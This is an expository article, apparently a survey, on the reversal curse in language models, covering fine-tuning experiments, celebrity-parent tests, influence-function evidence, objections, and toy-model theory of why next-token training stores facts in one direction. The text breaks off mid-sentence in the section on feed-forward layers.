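# The Reversal Curse and Other Failures of Language Models to Use Stored Facts at Any Size

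## How language models store facts and how their knowledge is tested

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model to produce a fact in the opposite order from the one in which it learned that fact. For example, a model that has read many times that a certain woman directed a certain film can name the film when given her name, but may fail to name her when given the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and found it at every model size they tried. Related failures appear when a model has to classify, compare, search or combine facts that it can recite one at a time. The extent to which larger and newer models overcome these limits is an open question. The answer bears on questions such as whether a model that has read descriptions of AI assistants could work out that it is the assistant described in one of them.

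### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. During training the network receives real text, and after each prediction an algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Models that work strictly from left to right in this way go by the name of autoregressive models, and they dominate the field. Such a model splits the probability of a whole text into a chain of next-token predictions:

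P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Berglund and colleagues used the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which is about a fictional person. If A is the name and B is the description, training on this sentence raises P(B given A), the probability of the description after the name. Answering a forward question, which gives the item that came first in the training text and asks for the second, depends on this probability. Answering a reverse question, such as "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", depends on P(A given B).

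Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the forward and reverse probabilities change together, because it converts one conditional probability into the other only when both describe the same event. Here, the training sentence puts the name before the film, while the reverse question begins a text that puts the film before the name. The model computes a probability for each string separately, and the formula above does not require the two to agree. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) states that the forward example does not directly reinforce the reverse prediction. A model could still link them by generalizing, as people do, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

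### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The fact about Daphne Barrington can reach a model by two routes, and the difference between them runs through all the research that follows.

A fact can be given to a model in the prompt, or in-context. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a statement followed immediately by a question that reversed it, with three solved examples to show the format. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored 97 percent in one direction and 100 percent in the other. The larger models, up to 175 billion parameters, scored 100 percent in both. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, put an entire training set of celebrity facts into the prompt at once, and the model still came close to a perfect score on the reversals. These models can therefore easily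 reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

A fact can also be stored only in the model's weights. The prompt then contains only the question, and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Out-of-context reasoning means using such facts without writing out any intermediate steps.

Whether a model can write intermediate steps before its answer matters because those steps move facts from its weights into its context. The steps are called a chain of thought, or "thinking" when developers have trained the model to write them. Suppose a user asks in what year the director of "A Journey Through Time" was born. If the model first writes "the director is Daphne Barrington", her name is in its context, and it then only has to recall her birth year. The model could also answer a reverse question by listing candidate directors and recalling the films of each, which turns one reverse question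 into several forward ones.

Letting a model write out its reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, can greatly improve its ability to combine stored facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) measured how often models combine two facts that they know individually. GPT-4o succeeded 92.8 percent of the time with a chain of thought and 7.6 percent without one. *Composition Collapse* (2026) counts only failures on facts that a model has shown it can reliably reproduce, and a chain of thought recovered 70 to 75 percent of those failures. Tests that permit written steps therefore measure a different ability from tests that forbid them, which explains many apparent contradictions in this literature. Jeon and colleagues point out that written steps help a model work with evidence it already has available but do not guarantee that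 it can retrieve a fact from its weights.

### Why researchers invent facts

Testing the weights on real facts is difficult because training corpora contain trillions of words, and it is hard to determine how often a given fact appeared or in which order its parts were stated. If a model names an actor when given his mother's name, it may have inverted "his mother is …", or its training data may have included a sentence that began with the mother. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents, and they called the conclusions tentative for this reason.

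Researchers usually fine-tune a model on invented facts, so that they know every document in which the model has seen them. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller set of documents. For their main test, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, each description meant to fit only one person, and sorted them into groups of thirty. Every document put the name first in one group and the description first in another. A third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn the pattern that such facts hold in both directions. Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases, and the test prompts used wordings that the model had not seen.

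Invented facts also need checking, because a model may be able to guess them. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about fictional events, then asked a strong model each question twice, once without the relevant document and once with it in the prompt. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that the model could not answer without the document. Lampinen and colleagues replaced real words with nonsense ones, in training sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". A model that had not been fine-tuned on these sentences scored near chance on the corresponding questions. Their larger test also included rephrased versions of the trained facts to confirm that the fine-tuned model had learned them, since we learn little from a failure on reverse questions if the model also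 fails the forward ones.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents only poorly imitates pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, and Berglund and colleagues list this among their limitations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when invented documents made up half or more of each training batch, the models seemed to memorize them word for word without generalizing, so they cut the share to 5 percent and filled the rest with ordinary web text. A model that fails after fine-tuning might have done better if the same fact had appeared in its pretraining data, among more varied text.

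*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 real facts from Wikipedia and measured encoding and recall separately, whereas an ordinary quiz score combines them. Encoding means that a model can reproduce a fact in a context like its training text, which the paper tested by supplying the passage that leads up to the fact and asking for the rest. Recall means that the model can produce the fact in answer to varied questions. A fact counted as encoded if the model got it right more than half the time on at least one of two such passages, and as known only if the model did so on each of four questions, two forward and two reverse. This kind of profiling works on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret, but researchers can't control what those models have read. Fine-tuning and profiling make up for each other's weaknesses,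 so a claim that holds up under both is well supported.

### Two ways of scoring an answer

Exact match is the simpler measure. The model generates an answer, usually by taking the most probable token at each step, and scores a point if the text matches the answer key. The score is easy to interpret and works well for short answers such as "Daphne Barrington", which leave little room for variation. With longer answers, a model can describe her film correctly and still score nothing because its wording differs from the key.

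Exact match also misses partial learning. If fine-tuning raised the probability of the right name after the film's title from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 150, the effect would be large, but the exact-match score would be zero both before and after. So researchers also measure the likelihood of the right answer. Since the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, they can check the probability of "Daphne Barrington" even if the model didn't produce it, and compare it with that of a random name from the same fine-tuning set. They need this comparison because fine-tuning makes all the names in the set more probable. If the right name is no more probable than a random one, there is no sign that the model has linked the film to its director. Berglund and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over ten phrasings for each of thirty names and ran two statistical tests for a difference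 between the right names and random ones.

Lampinen and colleagues used a related measure, scoring the right answer against several wrong ones without showing the model the options. The score depends heavily on which wrong answers are chosen. The celebrity facts had three wrong names for each right one, so random guessing would have scored 25 percent, yet the fine-tuned model scored near zero on reversals. It consistently favored names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, whatever the question was. A score below chance reflects a bias learned in training rather than greater ignorance.

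### What counts as a reversal

"A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand, and they mislead if taken literally. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the problem in terms of relations. A model handles statements of the form aRb, where R is a relation between a and b, but has trouble with bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a married couple. The valid inverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice". Exchanging the names alone gives "Bob's husband is Alice", which is false. Similarly, "dogs are mammals" inverts to "mammals include dogs", so a model is correct not to conclude that mammals are dogs.

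Some relations also have more than one right answer in one direction, such as a mother who has several children. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a child of a celebrity's parent, they asked each question ten times and counted it as correct if the celebrity's name came up at least once, so that naming a sibling on other tries would not count against the model.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) turns this point into an objection. It argues that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness", for example, means something different when reversed. Since models learn from ordinary sentences, there is little reason to expect them to treat "is" as a symmetrical sign of identity. The objection is fair when applied to the shorthand "A is B", but it is much weaker against the experiments, where the descriptions pick out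 one person or the inverse relation is spelled out. It is weaker still against the experiment in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026). That study trained models on most facts in both directions, to teach them that the relations were reversible, and tested them on the remaining facts, which they had seen in only one direction. Standard next-token models still scored near zero.

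Even without logical inference, a model that predicts text well should at least give "B is A" a higher probability after seeing "A is B". Models learn to predict what people write, and Berglund and colleagues argue that people who write "A is B" are more likely than others to also write "B is A".

### What "at every scale" can mean

Researchers often report that a failure persists across model sizes. That can describe quite different results.

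Accuracy may stay flat as models get larger. The GPT-3 models in the original reversal test spanned a five-hundredfold range of parameter counts, but their accuracy on reverse questions showed no trend with size. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found the same pattern for questions that join two facts. Accuracy stayed at chance for every model size, although the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. Such results suggest that adding parameters alone won't help models answer these questions.

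Forward and reverse accuracy may also rise together, with a constant gap between them. For example, forward accuracy might climb from 40 to 80 percent as models grow, while reverse accuracy climbs from 10 to 50 percent. The gap stays at 30 points, but among the facts that the model can produce forward, the share it cannot reverse falls from three quarters to three eighths (assuming that it never gets a fact right only in reverse). It therefore matters which figure a paper reports. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports the second kind for questions that join two facts. Its "compositionality gap" is the share of combined questions that a model answers wrongly when it answers both component questions correctly. In the Llama 3 family, this gap shrank from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters to 39 percent at 405 billion, but it did not improve between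 70 and 405 billion.

The weakest claim about size is that the largest model tested still fails. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of their facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking. This shows that the problem persists, but not how it changes with model size. Recent models also aren't necessarily large. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5, a reasoning-oriented model, on parent–child facts in one direction and got 3 percent or less in the other, but the version they used has only 4 billion parameters.

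### An assistant called Pangolin

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on documents about a fictitious chatbot called Pangolin. Some documents say that Latent AI, a fictitious company, makes Pangolin, and others say that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt asks how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German, and the model must answer without a chain of thought. The correct response is a reply in German.

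If the training documents say "Latent AI makes Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German", the model can get from Latent AI to Pangolin to German by using both facts in the order it learned them. If the first document says "Pangolin comes from Latent AI" instead, the model has to use that fact in reverse, which training may never have taught it to do. The same problem arises if the model has to get from its own tendency to answer in German to the name Pangolin.

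## Experiments showing that facts learned in one order fail in the other

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the reversal curse while working on the Pangolin project. Berglund and colleagues then designed three experiments to examine it directly. In two, they fine-tuned models on their own material, and in the other they asked existing models about real celebrities.

### Thirty invented celebrities in each order

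The first experiment used the names and descriptions that GPT-4 had made up. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that pairing them at random kept the invented facts from clashing with anything the models had already learned. In the training set, some facts put the name first, like the one about Daphne Barrington, some put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), and some appeared in both orders. Each group had thirty facts, with thirty paraphrases per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

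The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 at four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained each size three times with different random seeds, which change the chance elements of a training run. They then tested every fact with ten new wordings. The largest model gave these exact-match scores:

| Order of the fact in training | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
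|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The first row is the stronger evidence because a description is much harder to match word for word than a name. To score on a forward question, the model had to reproduce a whole description, and it did so for half of them. The reverse questions required only a name, but the model never produced the right one. In the second row, the reverse questions required a description, so a few of the answers marked wrong could have differed only slightly in wording from the correct ones.

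A score of zero is also below chance, since a model that picked at random among the thirty right names would score about 3 percent. The other half of the training set probably explains the shortfall. Its description-first documents trained the model to follow a description with one of thirty other names, such as Uriah Hawthorne, and those names are always wrong for the name-first facts.

### How probable was the right name?

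Berglund and colleagues compared the right name with a random one only for the name-first facts. They applied their two statistical tests to each of twelve runs (four model sizes, three seeds each). No p-value fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the lowest was 0.07.

In eleven of the runs, the correct name had an average log-probability of about −10.6, or a chance of roughly 1 in 40,000. The twelfth run, with the largest model, gave far lower values, around −19, for both correct and random names.

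In the published figures, the right name was *less* probable than the random one in eleven of the twelve runs, a pattern that the run-by-run tests do not detect. The exception was another run of the largest model. If each run were an independent coin toss, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

But the runs were not independent. All twelve used the same thirty facts, so whatever made the right names slightly less probable in one run could have done the same in the others. Some names are less probable than others, perhaps because they are longer or contain rarer words. The comparison names may also have been more probable because of the training. The paper describes them only as coming from the fine-tuning set, so some may have belonged to the description-first group, whose names the model had already learned to produce after a description. Either would skew the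 results in the table even if the model had learned nothing about who directed which film.

Repeating the training with new seeds tests whether a result depended on the accidents of one run, but not whether it would hold for facts other than the thirty in the sample. Thirty facts are also too few to reliably detect a modest effect. Judging from the published differences and p-values, the right name had to be about three to five times as probable as a random one for the test to detect the difference in a typical run, so it could easily have missed a name that had become twice as probable. The measured differences leaned in the opposite direction, which makes a hidden advantage of that kind unlikely for these thirty facts, but a larger set of facts would have been stronger evidence than more seeds.

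### Attempts to make reversal work

It is hard to prove that a model cannot do something, because another way of training it might succeed. Berglund and colleagues acknowledged this and tried several changes they thought might help.

They first varied the training settings. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-3 model with twenty combinations of learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how many documents go into each step), and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-1 with twelve. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout.

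The thirty paraphrases of each fact were meant to help the models use it. In the Pangolin study, models had linked facts from separate documents only when the training set held at least ten paraphrases of each fact. In this experiment, thirty paraphrases let the models answer forward questions in new wordings but did not help them answer reverse questions.

Showing the model thirty other facts in both orders did not help either. Thirty examples may have been too few to teach the pattern, but the standard models of Coda-Forno and colleagues also failed after seeing most of their facts in both orders.

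The researchers then enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact, for a total of 40,000 documents. The 350-million-parameter model scored 99.9 percent on forward questions about the description-first facts and 0.0 percent on reverse questions of both kinds. Its forward score on the name-first facts was only 9.8 percent, possibly because the more varied phrasing made an exact match less likely. This experiment was a single run of the smallest model, so its evidence is weaker than the main experiment's.

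They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead adjusts a set of artificial inputs placed before the text. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 on thirty variations of the one fact about Daphne Barrington. Afterward, the model predicted her name no better from the description of her film than from descriptions of other people.

### The same instruction with its parts rearranged

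Another experiment avoids the word "is" and tests whether a model can follow an instruction that appeared only in its training data. The researchers made 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One training set had instructions of the form "Answer X with Y", where X is the question and Y is the answer. The other gave the same instructions in the form "Answer with Y when you see X".

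Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions to give specific answers to 1,100 questions. One training set put the question before the answer in each instruction, and the other put the answer first. They trained each size on each set with five random seeds. For 1,000 of the questions, the training set also included the question followed by its answer, so that the models could learn to act on the instructions. The researchers then tested the models on the other 100 questions, for which the models had seen only the instructions. The models answered more than 80 percent correctly when the instructions had put the question first, and less than 7 percent when the instructions had put the answer first.

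In the second condition, the score fluctuated between 0 and 7 percent throughout training. The few correct answers probably did not come from the instructions. The answers in the dataset are related in subject to their questions, so a model that repeats a fitting answer from its training set will sometimes be right.

This result is harder to dismiss than the one about celebrities because both instructions mean the same thing, so a difference in meaning cannot explain the failure. The models had also been trained on a thousand cases that paired an answer-first instruction with a question-first exchange, but they did not extend the pattern to the other hundred.

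### Real celebrities and their parents

The best-known numbers come from an experiment without any fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues took the thousand most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. They then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child, and it came up with the celebrity for 33 percent of the pairs. In the paper's example, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. (A figure caption in the same paper puts the second score at 28 percent, without explaining the difference.)

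The two percentages have different denominators. The 79 percent is GPT-4's score on all the questions about parents, while the 33 percent covers only the pairs for which it had already named the parent correctly. Its score on parents within those pairs is 100 percent because they were selected that way. Quoting the gap as 100 against 33 would be misleading, because choosing facts the model gets right in one direction makes the other direction look worse by comparison. A two-way test would also start with pairs for which the model can name the child and then ask for the parent, but the paper has no such test.

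Selection alone does not explain the result, though. If GPT-4 were equally good in both directions over the whole list, and success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would have named the child for about 79 percent of the selected pairs. If the same well-documented families were easy in both directions, as seems likely, it would have done even better. It actually named the child for only 33 percent.

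The scoring was generous because the model needed only one success in ten attempts. If every pair were equally hard, a model that gave the right name on just 4 percent of its attempts would score about 33 percent under this rule. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the success rate for a single attempt could be between about 4 and 33 percent. Shared surnames may also have helped by giving away part of the answer. This is presumably why a list of hard test cases suggested in the online discussion of the paper consists of minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'.

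GPT-4's score may also have been too low, because OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals and because the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer. The researchers note that a slightly different prompt could raise the score. To check the privacy explanation, they put the same questions to Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained, with no later training in how to treat users. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

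Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often GPT-4's training data put the parent first. Berglund and colleagues suspect it rarely did, in which case the reversal curse would produce this gap. A difference in fame could also contribute. Many people may share an obscure parent's name, and a model has to find the one with a famous child, whereas "Tom Cruise" almost always refers to one person. The researchers later conceded that Cruise was a poor example because his mother goes by more than one name.

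The paper's controlled evidence comes from seven models: GPT-3 at 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and Llama-1 at 7, 13 and 30 billion. The researchers only observed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's failures show that a more capable model had a similar-looking gap, but not that the order of its training text caused it.

### Word order in pretraining

At about the same time, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found support for the order explanation without fine-tuning. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they applied influence functions to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how a model's output would change if one more piece of text were added to its training set. A high score means the added text would make a given continuation more probable.

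One study looked for the training passages that most favored "George Washington" as the ending of the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington." The top passages consistently mentioned the first president before they mentioned Washington. In larger models, the wording of these passages varied a good deal, but the order stayed the same. The study also found that larger models generally draw more on text that is related in meaning, even when it shares few words with the question, but this abstraction did not extend to word order.

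To test the pattern, Grosse and colleagues wrote their own training passages about invented facts, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They measured the influence of various sentences, meaning how much training on each would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sentences remained influential as long as they kept the meaning and put the name last. Influence dropped sharply, though not to zero, when the name came first.

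When the researchers then removed everything about Astrobia from the reversed sentence but kept the name, the influence stayed the same. That influence therefore came from the model seeing the words "Zorald Pfaff", which makes that name slightly more probable everywhere, and not from the link between the man and his office. A second invented fact, that a substance called Gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium, gave the same result. These results match the fine-tuning experiment, where the description also made the correct name no more likely than a random one.

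The effect also appeared in translation. When the prompt was to translate an English paragraph into Mandarin, the hundred most influential passages were mostly English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages within these passages, and influence generally fell by a factor of ten or more. In the example they print in full, it fell by only a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. But a passage with the Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence did not depend on the English.

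These are estimates of what training would do, and nobody retrained a model to confirm them. The method covers only small changes around the model's final weights and only some of the layers, and it could miss a model reorganizing its knowledge over a long training run. Grosse and colleagues state that models might still learn to generalize across word orders through some process like this. Their evidence is valuable mainly because its weaknesses differ from those of fine-tuning. It points to the same asymmetry in larger texts, in ordinary pretrained models, and on a task other than recalling facts.

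### Objections to small datasets and fine-tuning

Readers raised many objections in the comments on *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, who answered several of them there.

Thirty facts is very little compared with what a model learns in pretraining. The run with 40,000 documents partly addresses this concern, since it used about eleven times as many documents and reverse accuracy remained at zero. But the facts were no more connected, because each document was still a single sentence about one person and no two celebrities shared a document. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes generalized to reversals when the reversed facts were part of a larger structure of knowledge. The claim that fine-tuning never produces reversal is therefore too strong, and the original experiments support only a narrower claim about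 isolated facts.

A related objection is that fine-tuning causes the failure, and that pretraining on the same facts would have worked better. One reader argued that a strong model learns very firmly in pretraining that Daphne Barrington is nobody in particular, and that fine-tuning must first overcome this. If so, a weaker model might do better on reversals, but the 350-million-parameter model did not. The large models also answered forward questions about the same people, so whatever they had previously learned about Barrington did not stop them from learning the new facts.

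Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models because pretraining cost too much, which left open the possibility that fine-tuning caused the failure. In response, they cited the evidence from influence functions and the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also cited Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same failure at about the same time in models trained from scratch on invented facts. This last result is the most direct answer because it rules out fine-tuning as the cause.

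Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the failure persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few words or names account for much of any large body of text and most of the rest appear rarely. A larger corpus contains more sentences about Tom Cruise, so it is more likely to state facts about him in both orders, but it also includes more people who appear only once or twice, and it may state facts about them in only one order.

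In one reader's apparent counterexample to the reversal curse, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on an invented fact about Tom Cruise, with his name first, and could then produce his name from the invented description. The same procedure did not work for Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund and colleagues replied that with only one name in the training set, the model may have become more likely to say "Tom Cruise" in response to any question. Their own experiment had controlled for this by comparing the correct name with random names.

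The exchange also clarified that the researchers had trained the model on the whole of each document, including the name, and reversal still failed. If they had fine-tuned it to predict only the second part of each document, it would have had no practice in producing the name in the first part, and the failure would have been expected.

### Disagreement about what the failure means

The abstract in the post called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". Besides the objection that such sentences are often not reversible, one reader argued that if a model sees a statement many times in one order and never in the other, the absence is some evidence against the reverse. The same reader accepted, however, that people would consider the reversed sentence valid for facts like those in the experiment, and that a sufficiently good model should too. Berglund and colleagues had dropped the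 description from the abstract by the time they presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They wrote instead that models do not generalize a common pattern in their training set, and noted that models can reverse a fact in the prompt.

Other readers doubted that the failure matters. They argued that people will write down a fact they care about in both orders, so a model will learn both, and that it matters little whether a model can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if nobody ever asks. One of the researchers agreed that the effect is probably not a big deal in everyday use, and said it could hardly be a serious handicap if nobody had noticed it before. They countered that a model meant to help with original research has to use recent or neglected findings, which few people have written about and which may therefore exist in one order only. By this reasoning, the failure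 matters most for facts that are rare in the training data.

### Do people have the same trouble?

People also find it harder to recall things backward than forward. Most can recite the alphabet much faster from A to Z than from Z to A, and Berglund and colleagues cite a series of psychological studies that found the same asymmetry. In one of them, by Li and Lewandowsky in 1995, changing the visual and spatial layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different mechanisms. Research indicates that other primates often fail to transfer what they have learned in one temporal order to another.

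If people have a reversal curse too, the result is weaker evidence of a flaw specific to language models. Reciting a sequence backward is only a loose comparison, because it requires recovering many items in an unpracticed order, whereas a question about who directed a film asks for one associated item. Readers of the post proposed a better test, which would ask one group of people for Tom Cruise's mother and another for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They disagreed about the likely result. Some expected people to do worse when given only the mother's name. Others expected them to do better, since a person may recognize an obscure name without being able to produce it, and may find it easier to say who was born in Ulm than where Einstein was born.

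One of the researchers speculated that people also learn facts in one direction and make up for it by rehearsal. A student of Spanish who repeats "casa, house, casa, house" practices the pair both ways, and someone who thinks about a fact after reading it may do much the same without noticing. A model in ordinary training gets no such practice unless the text itself repeats the fact in the other order. In the psychological studies, people find one order harder than the other, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one they found in models, which showed no ability to reverse the facts.

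## Why next-word training stores a fact in one direction

Berglund and colleagues left the cause of the reversal curse mostly to later work, but they sketched a possible explanation. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, perhaps by changing the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. Changing the representation of B to carry information about A would also make sense, since a later text may mention B first. But each update depends only on the prediction the model has just made, in this case B from A, so they called the update "myopic".

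### One fact in one matrix

The idea becomes exact in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model reads one token and predicts the next, using a single matrix of adjustable weights, W. Every token has two fixed vectors (lists of d numbers). Its input vector x represents the token when the model reads it, and its output vector u represents it as a possible prediction. The score of B after A is

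score(B after A) = u_B · W x_A

To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the training text has A followed by B, one step of gradient descent adds this to W:

ΔW = η (u_B − ū) x_Aᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model gave them after A. The difference u_B − ū is therefore the model's error, and multiplying it by x_Aᵀ attaches the correction to the input A. The same step changes the reverse score by

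change in score(A after B) = η × [u_A · (u_B − ū)] × (x_A · x_B)

The last factor is the overlap of the two input vectors. If they are orthogonal (at right angles), the overlap is zero and the reverse score doesn't change. More training steps on the same pair would not change it either, because each one adds another multiple of x_Aᵀ.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with the vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) as both inputs and outputs. W starts at zero, so every token has a probability of 1/3 after every other. One training step on "A B" with η = 3 changes the scores after A to −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. The probability of B after A rises from 33 to 91 percent. The scores after B are all still zero, so the probability of A after B is still 33 percent.

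A small overlap between x_A and x_B does not make the model more likely to predict A after B. If x_A · x_B were 0.1, the scores after B would become −0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.1 for C, and the probability of A would fall to 30 percent. This happens because training the model to predict B after A also makes it slightly more likely to predict B after B. A and C still have equal scores, which matches the finding that the right name was no more probable than a random one.

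Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, positive or negative. That is 0.1 for vectors of 100 numbers, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. Widening this toy model therefore brings the effect on the reverse score closer to zero, so size alone does not help. This is consistent with the flat results across GPT-3 sizes.

The matrix has room for both directions, since adding a multiple of u_A x_Bᵀ would store the reverse fact without disturbing the forward one. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a larger component, a two-matrix layer that can return the subject, relation or answer of a fact with perfect accuracy, given the other two. But the construction uses three separate rows of weights for each pair of subject and answer. So a network can hold a fact in every direction, but only if something in training stores it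 that way.

The toy model leaves out that real models read many tokens at once and build up their vectors over many layers, and that training changes the vectors as well as the matrices that act on them. The changes to the vectors matter most here. Suppose a model has learned from many couples that "husband of" rotates a vector in a certain way and that "wife of" rotates it back. It could then learn "Alice's husband is Bob" by shifting the vectors of Alice and Bob until the "husband of" rotation carries Alice's onto Bob's, and it would answer the reverse question correctly without further training. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their sketch does not rule out a model that learns to store facts symmetrically. The published theories differ mainly on whether ordinary training ever finds such a solution.

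### Proofs for very small transformers

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyzed nearly the same one-matrix model. Their tokens have random vectors, which are close to orthogonal but not exactly so. The training data contain every pair in both orders except one, which appears only forward, and the test is to reverse that one. They measured success by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so a lower loss is better. Writing L for the training loss and L_rev for the loss on the reversed pair, they proved that throughout training

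L_rev(now) / L_rev(start) ≥ (L(now) / L(start))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are wide enough. With ε = 0.01, the training loss could fall a thousandfold and the reverse loss would still be at least 93 percent of its starting value.

Zhu and colleagues then studied a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Each training sentence has three tokens, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Training again includes many pairs in both orders and some in only one. For pairs seen in only one order, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in that order as training continues. In the reverse order it never rises above 1/M, where M is the size of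 the vocabulary, so the model does no better than guessing at random. The weight from A to B grows while the weight from B to A stays where it started, which they call weight asymmetry.

The theorems give only limited evidence about whether a model can learn reversal from pairs shown in both orders. In the one-matrix model with orthogonal vectors, each ordered pair has its own entry in the matrix, so learning to reverse one pair cannot affect another. The one-layer transformer has a similar limitation. When it predicts the third token of a three-token sentence, the last token it has read is the arrow, which cannot attend to itself, so the prediction depends only on the entity at the start. The model therefore cannot learn that one arrow is the inverse of the other. The proofs show that next-token training does not automatically teach reversal, but they leave open whether a transformer with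 more layers could learn it from examples.

For deeper models, Zhu and colleagues relied on experiments. Their main model has 24 layers and a vocabulary of 800 tokens, with one token per entity. They trained it for 3,000 passes on 340 sentences, which covered 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The model learned these sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 reversed sentences left out of training, its probability for the right token stayed at or below chance. Its scores for one entity following another were all close to zero in the untrained direction. The result held with 12 and 48 layers, with names of two or three tokens, and whether or not training could change the token vectors. After training, the vectors of different tokens were still nearly orthogonal, as the theory assumes.

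Zhu and colleagues point out a flaw in a seemingly simple fix, training with a symmetric loss that rewards the reverse prediction along with the forward one. A model trained this way on "John is tall" would also learn to produce "tall is John".

Zhu and colleagues had simplified the attention layer by merging two matrices into one. Ma and colleagues kept the matrices separate, as in a real attention layer, which passes information through their product. This could have changed the result, because gradient descent on a product tends toward solutions with few independent patterns, and such a solution might fill in the reverse entries without any training on them. They proved that it doesn't if the data contain only forward facts. When asked for Bob's wife, the trained model gives the right woman exactly the same score as all the others. Unlike the earlier one-layer model, theirs represents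 the two relations differently, because they assumed that the inverse relation's vector is the opposite of the forward one's. The same model does learn to reverse once the training data also include statements that map each name to itself, so the failure depends on the data as well as on the direction of prediction.

### Feed-forward layers as one-way stores

Research on where trained models keep their facts points in a similar direction. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work like a lookup table. In simplified form, such a layer computes

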